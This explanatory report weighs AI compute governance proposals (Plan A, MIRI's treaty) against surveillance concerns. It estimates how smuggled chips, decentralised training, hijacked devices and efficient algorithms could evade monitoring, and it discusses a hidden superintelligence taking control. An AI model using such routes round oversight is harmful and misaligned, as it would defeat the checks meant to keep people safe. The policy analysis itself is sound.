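Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Developers would keep training AI in the meantime, up to roughly the most capable AI they could still control. Governments would therefore need to know much more about a data centre than whether anyone is training a large model there.

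The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the rules that would apply to chips. Factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres would need strong protection against cyberattack, and their chips would eventually run cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Data centres would use cruder kill switches until that software was ready.

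A data centre that trained models would publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. It would also have to be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed to run.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would go much further. Under the plan, research data centres are separate from those that serve customers, and private companies still own both. American and Chinese auditors make sure that each company logs its research. Nobody can view a model's weights directly, but the code is open to view, and a public database records everything that goes into or out of the research centres. Members of the public can buy computing time there and run experiments with the same access as a company's own researchers.

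The group hopes that outsiders would then catch mistakes in a company's argument that its model is safe. It also expects that companies would race less hard for better algorithms if they had to share them immediately. It prefers this degree of openness but says Plan A could work with less.

Customers' use of AI would come under three sets of rules:

- AI systems that do AI research would run inside the research centres under special controls.
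- Operators would have to log what AI does in other dangerous work, such as making robots or chip-making equipment, or research relevant to engineered pandemics.
- Chatbots and most office work could run with zero data retention, but only models behind the leading ones could offer this in full.

Safety researchers would also receive some records from the third group, if those records came from systems without zero data retention. So someone who asked a leading model about an illness or used it to write a private letter would have less protection than the phrase "zero data retention for consumers" suggests.

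Plan A would also limit the production of chips and robots by making companies buy tradable permits. In its reply to Krier, the AI Futures Project defends the permits as the least intrusive way to do this and denies that they amount to central planning, but accepts that governments would be more involved in AI than they are now. Industry that relied heavily on AI would have to operate in special economic zones, with monitoring like that in the data centres. Regulators would therefore oversee part of the manufacturing economy as well as chip companies, though they would still be watching businesses.

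Developers could not release new open-weight models after 2030. The group argues that removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less computation than training a new model from published code, so weights are more useful to criminals and secret projects than algorithms are. Ordinary people would keep their phones, laptops and chatbots, but could no longer download the newest models and run them at home.

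A stricter limit on AI can mean less intrusion into data centres. The *Transparency Plan* says that if governments banned large-scale AI research, as MIRI proposes, they could enforce the ban with declarations and physical inspections, without digital access to the computers. Plan A allows better AI and more research, but auditors must examine both more closely.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

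Alexander wrote his essay in July 2026 because critics were calling Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon." He distinguishes the direct harm of a regulation, which is that people can't get the thing it restricts or must pay more for it, from the indirect harm that comes from enforcement. The American ban on cocaine directly affected people who wanted cocaine, but it also led to police raids without warning, street searches and violent cartels.

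He guesses that the direct harm from Plan A's chip rules would be a price rise of a few percent, which falling costs would soon cancel. Predictions of a surveillance state must therefore be about enforcement, and here he compares AI chips with controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall:

| | Controlled medicines in the United States | AI chips under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | Register and accept inspections | Register and accept inspections |
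| Business customers | Pharmacies register, accept inspections and prove that their stock is secure | Companies such as Google register, accept inspections and ask permission to resell |
| The public | Pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors in the state can search | Owners of phones and laptops need no licence |

These rules are a nuisance. Doctors fill in forms and argue with pharmacists, patients miss prescriptions, and there are sometimes crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and most people who don't make or take such drugs never notice the rules. Alexander thinks chips would be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them.

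The comparison shows that a government can track a dangerous product through its supply chain for decades and stay a democracy. It's less reassuring about enforcement than Alexander suggests, because the law that makes Xanax factories register also bans cocaine, and police can arrest someone who has Xanax without a prescription. The raids he deplores are part of the same system as the paperwork he describes, and they target people who make or sell drugs outside the registered supply chain.

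Small illegal operators can grow or cook many drugs, and even a few grams are worth selling. They can't make an H100 chip, and a single smuggled one is of little use for training a leading model. While this remains true, chip regulation should look more like the inspection of drug factories than like the war on drugs. If people could do dangerous work with a few ordinary computers, Alexander's own example would lead us to expect much harsher measures.

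He concedes three costs to freedom and calls them substantial:

- The chip industry would go from about average in how strictly it is regulated to stricter than 95% of American industries.
- If phones and computers became so numerous that together they could replace AI chips, governments might have to tax them for a time, until manufacturers redesigned them so that they couldn't train AI.
- Companies could no longer train new open-weight models.

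The first is an informal estimate. Alexander estimated a change from the 40th percentile to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted estimated one from the 20th to the 95th. Claude Fable, an AI model, gave 60th to 97th. The second might never happen, because it depends on explosive economic growth that would multiply the number of consumer devices.

Alexander also answers people who think such rules are too strict for a danger nobody has yet demonstrated. He doesn't expect any government to adopt Plan A soon. In the scenario, politicians ignore the idea until 2028 or 2029, when the danger has become hard to miss. Until then he wants only cheap and reversible steps. This is a good reply to a complaint about timing, but governments would then be building the inspection system in a hurry, when they were most frightened.

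### Ending open-weight models without searching computers

Alexander says that under Plan A, governments would ban open-weight models without checking what people have on their computers, licensing consumers or trying to hunt down existing models. New ones would stop appearing because the few companies that can afford to train them would obey the law. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train. Most are Chinese, so the decision would rest largely with the Chinese government and a handful of Chinese technology companies.

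He suspects people might lose little from the ban on open-weight models. If a leading model costs $10 billion to train in 2030, companies may not want to give it away in any case. Even without Plan A, governments might ban these models, because developers can't add safeguards against hacking to a model once its weights are public.

In exchange, Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that any other company with enough computing power could build a similar one. The planners expect that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. A citizen whose government censored domestic AI could then use a foreign model.

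Alexander is less optimistic than the planners. A government could pass the ban and leave out the duty to publish. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, as the United States already does with some software, and he expects the companies to comply. The people able to get around such a block are mostly those who could have run an open-weight model. He concludes that the loss of freedom is real but has nothing to do with surveillance.

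Industrial regulation is enough to control the production of AI models. A state can stop publishers from printing a book without searching anyone's shelves, and far fewer organizations can produce a $100 million model than can print a book. But a ban on production doesn't remove copies that already exist. Thieves might steal the weights of a newer model and post them online, or an employee might leak them, and the police could then remove them from private computers only by searching for them.

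The AI Futures Project wants companies to guard model weights well enough to resist foreign intelligence services. It says a leak would help secret projects and increase misuse, but would not necessarily be fatal. Its plan can leave home computers alone because it tolerates some leaks. A government that thought a single leaked model could end civilization would find it much harder to regulate only the companies that make models.

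### From regulating companies to regulating people

MIRI's limit on private chips is one of its two proposals that go beyond ordinary industrial regulation. The limit would apply to everyone, including people with no business to regulate, and it is well below the size of cluster that MIRI is confident could be found. To enforce it, governments would examine sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, protect whistleblowers and send the police after suspected smugglers. MIRI considered registering every chip as powerful as one H100, but left this out because it expects few such chips to be unaccounted for once governments have listed the large clusters.

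A limit like this intrudes on the people who break it, but everyone else barely notices it. Governments already ban private citizens from owning certain weapons and radioactive materials, and they do so without watching the whole population. One important difference is that the dangerous quantity of chips keeps shrinking.

Scher and colleagues are open about this. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same degree of control, a regulator would have to cut the largest permitted private cluster at the same rate:

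| Years of unrestricted research | Equivalent of a 16-chip limit | Equivalent of an 8-chip limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Within three years, either rule would have to restrict people who own a single H100. If the trend continued, the authors write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

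A sudden discovery could also make the rules ineffective with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would normally take roughly two years. Other approaches to AI might need far less computation than current ones.

The treaty would therefore restrict research too. It would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would class each kind of work as prohibited or as controlled, which means they would monitor it. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

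American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside some organisations. The treaty calls for penalties severe enough to deter violations, and a footnote suggests that governments might consider treating the deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

How many people this would affect depends on where officials draw the line. The authors give rough figures:

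| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Researchers at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Tracking the first two groups would involve fewer than one person in 100,000 worldwide. That is very far from Bostrom's high-tech panopticon, but it goes beyond regulating factories because officials would be watching people for what they know, including some who had left the field and owned no special equipment. Matthew Barnett predicted that a lasting pause would mean policing what is ordinarily free speech, and MIRI's researchers accept that it would for this one subject. They cite the American rules on nuclear secrets as a precedent, but note that it remains unsettled whether those rules are constitutional.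 In 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work, before the Supreme Court could decide.

The research ban doesn't need to catch everyone to be useful. Most researchers want a legal job, and the authors expect that governments could slow the field greatly by first restricting publication and funding. They concede that a small group working on an unusual idea with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

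Plan A takes a milder approach to the same problem. It limits how fast AI companies may improve their algorithms and bans the most dangerous kinds of research, but it doesn't stop researchers from sharing ideas. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter objected that somebody would probably publish a method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Someone replied on behalf of the plan that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe and were also a bad idea for the usual reasons, but left the option open if there were enough political support.

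Another participant proposed leaving research mostly alone and severely restricting the supply of chips, and guessed that this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. This proposal is the closest of these schemes to pure industrial regulation, but it also depends the most on chips remaining necessary, because it would not stop people from learning to do without them.

### What becomes harder with delay

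MIRI's draft mostly leaves AI users alone because it assumes that existing models are safe enough to run. MIRI wrote in 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. If a model can do serious AI research, or cause a catastrophe by itself, governments have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new models. MIRI says this would take more invasive measures, and that monitoring might become impossible if AI advanced far enough before a treaty.

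Plan A, which would take effect later and allow more capable AI, already includes some of those measures through its logging of high-risk work. Supporters of industrial regulation have a reason to want that regulation early, because a government that could limit AI by inspecting factories in one year might have to read records of people's AI use a few years later to get the same protection.

Governments could prepare to limit AI without imposing any limits now. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* proposes a chip registry, and equipment that would restrict a data centre to running existing models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends building a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify, funding research on verification, and giving intelligence agencies their own means of monitoring AI computing. These measures would let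 a government slow AI later if it chose to. Apart from the intelligence agencies' work, they would affect only companies that own large numbers of chips.

Supporters of both designs also argue that critics compare them with the wrong alternative. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. But they expect that without a treaty, a private company will build superintelligence and between one and ten people will control it, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. To limit abuse, they propose to keep powers narrow, share control between countries and make the system transparent.

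This comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Someone who expects AI to improve more slowly, or power to remain spread among many companies, has no reason to accept new state powers as the lesser danger. The proposed safeguards are also less developed than the inspections. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its views on how the United States would govern AI at home as especially uncertain, partly because the subject is further outside its authors' expertise.

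None of these authors expects the chokepoint to last indefinitely. MIRI's researchers want their treaty to hold for as long as the danger does, but concede that this may not be practical. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the need for enormous computing power "won't last forever." They write that even if governments banned new models and large data centres, people could study existing models, learn something about how intelligence works, and use it to invent methods efficient enough to escape monitoring.

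## How long scarce chips can keep dangerous AI out of reach

Both sides of the AI debate expect the chip chokepoint to fail eventually. Until it does, governments could inspect factories and data centres and leave everyone else alone. That arrangement could last a generation if the failure is forty years off, but five years would give governments little more than enough time to hire the inspectors.

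To estimate when scarce chips will stop keeping dangerous AI out of reach, one needs to know how much compute a dangerous model takes, how much a person could gather unnoticed, and how quickly the requirement falls. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, so people usually substitute the largest training run on record, which at least shows what today's leading models take.

### The largest runs and the rates of progress

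Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it has identified, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 took perhaps ten times as much. The hardware for runs of that size exists. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so that site could train a Grok 4 in about a month.

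This growth keeps the leaders far ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't make any particular capability harder to reach. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen stays just as dangerous after the leaders build better ones. For a ban, the important rate is how fast the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls, which depends on algorithms and hardware.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. At the 8.4-month rate, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, close to the factor of three that MIRI's researchers use. The estimate predates models that reason at length before answering, so it may be a poor guide to current methods.

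Hardware improves more slowly. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says that the price of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year, which halves it about every two years. Together, the two kinds of progress make the same result nearly four times cheaper each year. Kembery quotes a forecast from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of a thousandfold fall in five years, which implies the same rate.

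### Eight chips against a data centre

Yudkowsky and Soares would let people own about eight H100 chips without monitoring. Suppose somebody ran eight of them for a year at 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips did 40% of the arithmetic they could do in theory:

8 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^23 FLOP

Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much. For eight chips to match it in a year, algorithms would have to become 5,000 times more efficient, which takes about 12.3 doublings:

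years = log₂ 5,000 × doubling time in years

| Doubling time of efficiency | At the measured rate | At half that rate | At a quarter of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 months | 5 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| 8.4 months | 9 years | 17 years | 34 years |
| 13 months | 13 years | 27 years | 53 years |

The central estimate of nine years is close to Plan A's assumption. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan allows ten years before compute that nobody can track becomes feasible.

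The slower columns matter because a ban on large training runs would probably slow research as well. Researchers test ideas on the same kind of chips that they use for training, so when the supply of chips stops growing, the number of experiments stops growing too. A member of the AI Futures Project used the group's forecasting model to estimate this effect. In the model, if compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, software progress would gradually fall towards 30% of its normal speed, averaging about half speed over the first twelve years. Half speed corresponds to 17 years in the middle row of the table. To hold software progress at a quarter of its normal speed, governments would probably have to restrict research as well as large training runs.

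In the same model, the effect of a freeze on compute growth depends heavily on when it starts. A freeze in early 2027 delayed fully automated programming from 2030 to 2039, while one in early 2029 delayed it by only about a year. These dates come from one model with one forecaster's inputs and shouldn't carry much weight, but the reason for the difference is simple: a freeze stops new chips from arriving without removing existing ones, and by 2029 the model's world had many more chips to experiment on.

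The example leaves out several things that would bring the date closer, most importantly better hardware. A limit of eight H100s, or their equivalent in newer chips, would hold back people who obey it, but someone who breaks the law is limited by money and by the risk of being caught. Eight H100s cost about $320,000 at the price Alexander gives. If the same money bought more computation every year, at the rate he reports, the nine years would shrink to about six. In the slowest column, where algorithmic progress runs at a quarter of its measured rate, falling hardware prices would cut the wait from 34 years to 14. Governments that slowed research but let chips get cheaper would therefore lose most of the delay they had gained.

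A careful smuggler might also own more than eight chips. MIRI's researchers think that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find, and a smuggler with 100 chips would reach the same point two and a half years sooner at the central rate. The treaty's figures are also based on chips doing about two and a half times as much useful work as in the example, partly because they can calculate faster at lower precision. That brings the date forward by about another year.

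Other omissions mean that small operators would take longer to catch up. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. Standard training methods need around 16 bytes for each parameter, so a model of more than about 40 billion parameters wouldn't fit without awkward and slow workarounds. The example also gives the owner one attempt a year and assumes that it succeeds, while a leading developer runs many experiments before the final training run. And it assumes that every improvement found in a large laboratory works equally well on eight chips, but some help only in very large runs. One commenter on *AI 2040* guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is anywhere near right, small operators would catch up much later than the table suggests.

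A year is also a long time to train a model. Epoch AI reports that runs of more than about nine months are usually a bad investment. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and finish ahead of one who began earlier. A ban would slow those improvements and so weaken the reason to wait, and a patient violator might then reasonably run the same machines for several years.

The choice of Grok 4 as the target matters as much as any of this. Grok 4 was a leading model in 2025 and did not end civilization, so a model that could may need more compute. If the first such model takes ten times as much, the wait grows by a little over two years at the central rate and by nine years at a quarter of that rate. If it takes a thousand times as much, the total wait at the quarter rate is more than sixty years.

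A ban would also start with far more than eight chips outside official control. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the regime would track 98.5% of AI chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 at about 15.7 million H100 equivalents. If 1.5% of that went missing, it would equal about 235,000 H100s, enough at 40% utilisation for six Grok 4 training runs in a year. No single smuggler would own them all, and most would be in small lots. But a government that had hidden a large share of them before the agreement could do far more than the person with eight.

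### Pooling other people's computers

Someone without a data centre could try to combine computing power from many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, a developer spreads one run over several data centres, usually because no single site can get enough electricity. The largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute their own machines and nobody coordinates the whole. A regulator can deal with ordinary distributed training by inspecting each of the company's sites, though a government could hide a project by distributing it across many small buildings. With decentralised training, there is no obvious company to license.

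Alexander writes that the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. Epoch AI's figures support him. The three largest decentralised runs it had found by December 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 0.01% to 0.1% of Grok 4's total. But decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, four times as fast as the largest centralised ones. If both trends continued through 2026, the largest decentralised run would now be around 0.4% of the size of the largest centralised one.

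Slow connections are the main technical difficulty. During training, machines must keep exchanging corrections to the model's parameters, and a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. With the simplest method, training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years. Engineers get around this by letting each machine work alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its results, and by compressing what it sends. These shortcuts waste some computation. Epoch AI estimates that a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much compute to reach the same quality.

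Epoch AI thinks these techniques could probably support a training run on the scale of the leading models, but that finding enough computers will be harder. Its best comparison is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research. At its peak, the network could have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much computation as GPT-4's training took. People also build large networks when it pays. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a data centre that could train a model several times larger than Grok 4. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects won't catch up with the leaders this decade.

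That is reassuring only about the race for the best model, because a fixed capability is just as dangerous whoever is ahead. A network the size of Folding@home would have a twenty-fifth of the computing power needed to train Grok 4, and at the central rate of algorithmic progress that gap would close in a little over three years. Allowing for the sixfold waste, it would take about five. During a ban, most of the protection would come from the difficulty of recruiting in secret. Folding@home got so large because it could advertise for volunteers, and an illegal project would have to find them without alerting the police.

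Criminals or a government might instead use people's devices without permission. Alexander reports that Plan A estimates one leading training run would need 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. That is hundreds of millions of devices, and he thinks not even the Chinese government could use so many in secret.

If total consumer hardware seemed on course to reach about twice its present level, Plan A would cap production through tradable permits, require redesigned chips, or do both, with the cap covering only chips of the old design. Alexander expects the total to reach that level in the mid-2030s if there is no economic explosion.

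If the number of devices doubled, a training run would need half the share of them. Better algorithms could reduce that share far more. At the central rate, algorithms become a hundred times more efficient in less than five years; at a quarter of that rate, this takes almost nineteen. After a hundredfold improvement, the same result would take 0.05% to 0.1% of today's devices, or several million. Criminals have already taken over millions of computers at a time to send spam, though coordinating them to train a model would be much harder. A cap on consumer hardware therefore helps mainly if something else is holding back research on algorithms.

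Redesigning chips to block forbidden uses would be ordinary industrial regulation, since the law would apply to chip makers and nobody would monitor the owners. But AI training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is also useful for graphics, engineering and science. A chip that blocked the forbidden uses would sometimes block a legal one, and people would resent being blocked by their own computers, as many already resent copy protection.

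### Models that people have already downloaded

Limiting access to chips restricts training AI models much more than running them. A small group with the eight chips in the example couldn't train a leading model in a thousand years, but it could still run one. By the usual rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, those chips could produce about 16,000 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion parameters. That is enough for about 300 copies to work at once, each writing 50 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone can read.

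Memory limits home users more than speed does. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and one with 30 billion takes up 15. A good gaming computer can hold only the smaller one. So before people can run a leading capability at home, somebody has to publish the weights of a model that has it, and somebody has to reproduce that capability in a small enough model.

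The first step has been quick, since open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. In July 2026 Alexander expected open models to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months if trends held. The American government had temporarily banned Fable because of worries about hacking and terrorism, and Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos to the public. On the second step, Kembery describes Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from artificial textbook material and matched rivals with about twice as many parameters.

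A government has fewer options at each stage of a model's life. Before training, it can deny the developer chips. Between training and release, it can make the developer guard the weights and control who uses the model. After release, it can order hosting companies to stop offering the model, which would end most large-scale use. Copies on private machines will keep working until the hardware fails, and stopping their use would take monitoring of the machines themselves.

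A training ban therefore protects people only from models nobody has released yet. This limit matters little if the most capable open-weight model on the day of the ban is harmless, but if that model can already help an amateur make a weapon, the ban comes too late to prevent that danger, however well inspectors guard the chip factories. Each year without a ban adds better models to those people have already downloaded.

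Owners can also improve an old model. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a project in which the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to further train an existing open-weight model in reasoning. This kind of training consists mostly of having the model attempt problems, which separate computers can do with little communication. Decentralised groups are therefore much better placed to upgrade somebody else's model than to build their own. Without an exemption, MIRI's draft treaty would forbid giving an older model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training, an amount eight H100s can do in a year.

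### Stopping progress instead of watching users

If cheap chips and efficient methods never arrived, preventing the training of dangerous AI would not require policing home computers. In 2026, members of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argued over whether governments could prevent both developments. Adam Scholl began by saying that it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. He still strongly favours banning AI data centres or powerful chips, because present methods are so inefficient that a ban might delay superintelligence by years or even decades. But he doubts that anything as mild as international inspections of nuclear sites could prevent it for centuries.

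Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, answered that the laptop problem might be more than a hundred years away. He objected to treating falling costs as inevitable. He argued that governments could stop the industry from improving transistors, or stop research into better algorithms, if further progress threatened to leave a choice between total surveillance and catastrophe. He was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, and that independent researchers wouldn't reach that point any time soon.

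His model was nuclear technology, where he credited the International Atomic Energy Agency with sharply curtailing research into cheaper weapons. Another participant tested this against the example of laser uranium enrichment, which Bostrom also mentions. Anyone who openly built a laser system to enrich uranium by the kilogram would get a visit from the authorities. But university physicists freely invent and publish new lasers and separation techniques, any of which might make enrichment easy, and the participant's own doctoral supervisor had written a chapter on the subject without any warning. Habryka accepted this description and proposed treating AI the same way. Officials would leave computer science in general alone, but would visit anyone who tried to publish a way to double the efficiency of training.

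The nuclear example supports him less than it seems to. As the same participant pointed out, governments could still control uranium even if enrichment became easy. A government that let efficient AI methods spread would have only chips left to control, and those methods make chips less necessary.

Nick Tarleton raised a different problem with the comparison. Few people want to improve nuclear weapons in their spare time, but many would want to keep working on AI after a ban closed the laboratories, and stopping them would take heavier restrictions on speech. Habryka thought the difference was largely due to stigma. If people came to see AI research as they see work on nuclear weapons, money and talent would go elsewhere and little policing would be needed. He thought a world willing to adopt such a ban would probably have that stigma already, but admitted that the stigma might not last.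 Tarleton agreed that stigma would reduce the need for force. Scholl was less hopeful, because intelligent, well-meaning people can easily come to believe that building superintelligence would be wonderful, while hardly anyone believes that about creating a pandemic.

Habryka also proposed requiring every AI chip that costs more than about $1,000 to run only code signed by an approved authority. He noted that iPhones, Android phones and games consoles already work this way and that their owners hardly notice. Tarleton replied that no law requires this of phones, and that anyone who dislikes it can buy an unrestricted computer. He was open to calling the measure no more invasive than nuclear inspections if it exempted ordinary processors and only a few chip makers had to comply. The measure wouldn't require surveillance, because the chips needn't report anything to the government. But whoever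 signed the code would decide what people could run on them, and could refuse a secure messaging program as easily as an AI model. Unlocked chips that people already owned would also keep working until they wore out.

Another commenter thought all this would delay dangerous AI less than Habryka hoped. Researchers can test many ideas on small machines, so limits on large clusters wouldn't stop discoveries unless governments also suppressed publication. AI hardware is also useful for many other tasks, and the commenter expected that in fifteen years any serious computing cluster, such as one used to render films, could train a better model than today's best. Habryka agreed that some research and publishing would have to stop, but doubted that results from small experiments carry over so easily to large models.

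They came closest to agreeing about sudden breakthroughs. Habryka called these the big "if" in his position, and said it might be worth giving up substantial civil liberties to guard against one, but only after governments had taken the basic steps that work if no breakthrough happens. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), one contributor to the discussion argues that drastic improvements that work with far less compute than the leading models use have been rare, and sees no reason why Plan A would make them more common. Their rarity so far is good evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about several decades in which a chip shortage gives every remaining researcher a reason to look for methods that don't need many chips.

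Tarleton expects that theoretical work alone could produce a much more efficient kind of AI. He also noticed that the others were discussing two different predictions. The first is that a single computer will be enough to train a dangerous model, but only after researchers have learned how from much larger experiments. In that case, closing the large data centres would delay the invention, and industrial regulation could work for a long time. The second is that a single computer will be enough even for the discovery, which could then come from someone who has never needed permission to buy a chip.

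## How reliable a ban must be, and what past bans required

Some people will break any ban. People still commit murder, yet hardly anyone concludes that laws against murder are useless or that every home needs a police camera. A ban's success depends on its leakage, which is the share of forbidden activity that escapes enforcement, and on how much harm each escaped violation does. A government that can tolerate 5% leakage can use methods that would be inadequate if it had to prevent every violation.

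### How much leakage is tolerable

When harm grows with the number of violations, partial enforcement is useful. If the police stop 70% of the trade in stolen credit card numbers, they prevent roughly 70% of the resulting fraud. They don't need to reach any particular level of reliability, and they can stop adding surveillance once the next measure would cost more than the fraud it prevents.

When one violation could destroy everything, the government needs every attempt to fail. If *N* independent attempts each have a chance *q* of getting through, then

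chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose a government wants to keep that chance at or below 10%. The leakage it can accept depends heavily on how many people try:

| Serious attempts while the ban lasts | Highest tolerable leakage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 0.2% |
| 8,000 | 0.0013%, or one in 76,000 |

The last row corresponds to the size of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual and requires the kind of policing he describes. The first two rows fit an activity that only a few governments or very large companies could attempt. A scarce input reduces the number of attempts and also lets intelligence agencies concentrate on a handful of suspects whose buildings they can photograph from space.

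A ban meant to delay a technology can succeed even if violators eventually build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-Chinese agreement that nobody enforced in other countries would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. MIRI's researchers consider both delays far too short, but either might be enough for someone who needed only six months to finish a safety test.

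Whether a leaky ban has failed depends on its aim, as American chip export controls show. A report in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI compute and about 4% of the world's. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could do about 17 training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year. If the controls were meant to make it impossible for China to train a leading model, they failed. They may still have slowed Chinese companies, which had to pay smugglers and presumably got fewer chips than they would have bought openly.

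### Superintelligence and the misuse of existing models

Scher and colleagues accept that AI could set off wars or help terrorists make biological weapons, and that the results could be worse than anything in history. They think humanity would probably survive these disasters, but they don't expect it to recover if a superintelligence takes control. Because they think a single successful violation could lead to that, they want a halt that covers every relevant company and government.

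A commenter on *AI 2040* held an extreme form of this view. If somebody discovered a very efficient method for building superintelligence and only the American and Chinese governments had that method, the commenter would still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. Another participant asked how an agreement could survive at that point, since each government could use the method without the other knowing. Inspectors and home surveillance would do little to stop two governments that had the method and a few ordinary computers.

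Plan A also treats superintelligence as a danger, but it tolerates some leakage because it expects a secret project to move slowly. One participant in the debate about it added that a secret AI might need robots and factories before it could defeat anyone. Other governments would probably notice these and could bomb them. That would give the world another chance to stop the AI, unless it could invent a decisive weapon that somebody could build in a basement.

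A stricter ban can make each violation more dangerous. A hidden project with 100,000 chips matters little while legal developers have better AI and hundreds of times as many chips. If everyone else had dismantled their data centres, the same project might have the most powerful AI in the world. If governments also closed the chip factories, though, the project would have trouble replacing worn-out chips.

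Barnett's police-state argument also assumes that enforcement must be near-perfect, but only because a single breach would end the pause. A government that shared his doubts about catastrophe would have little reason to put a camera in every home to protect its pause. His prediction applies best to a government that believes a single breach would be catastrophic but has still let the hardware needed for one become cheap.

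Most misuse of existing models does harm that adds up gradually. A developer's safeguards reduce the total each time they prevent a scam or the hacking of a company, even if other criminals use an open-weight model. So governments can leave old models on people's computers and still reduce the damage by regulating the companies that serve most users.

Engineered pathogens are the main exception. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all the AI experts asked about their worst fear named a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. Axios describes this as plausible but not likely. It also reports a study in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. If one release could kill billions and an amateur could make it with a downloaded model, almost no leakage would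 be tolerable. But a model can supply only instructions. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and some skill with living cells, and governments can control some of these without searching anyone's computer.

### The record of five kinds of control

Governments have tried to limit dangerous technologies before, with very different amounts of surveillance.

| | Input under control | Parties the authorities watch | Methods | Known failures |
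|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and enriched uranium | States and more than 1,000 sites | Material accounts, inspections, cameras, sampling | Nine armed states |
| Chemical weapons | Certain toxic chemicals and their ingredients | States and several thousand industrial sites | Declarations and inspections | Attacks by Aum Shinrikyo and Syria |
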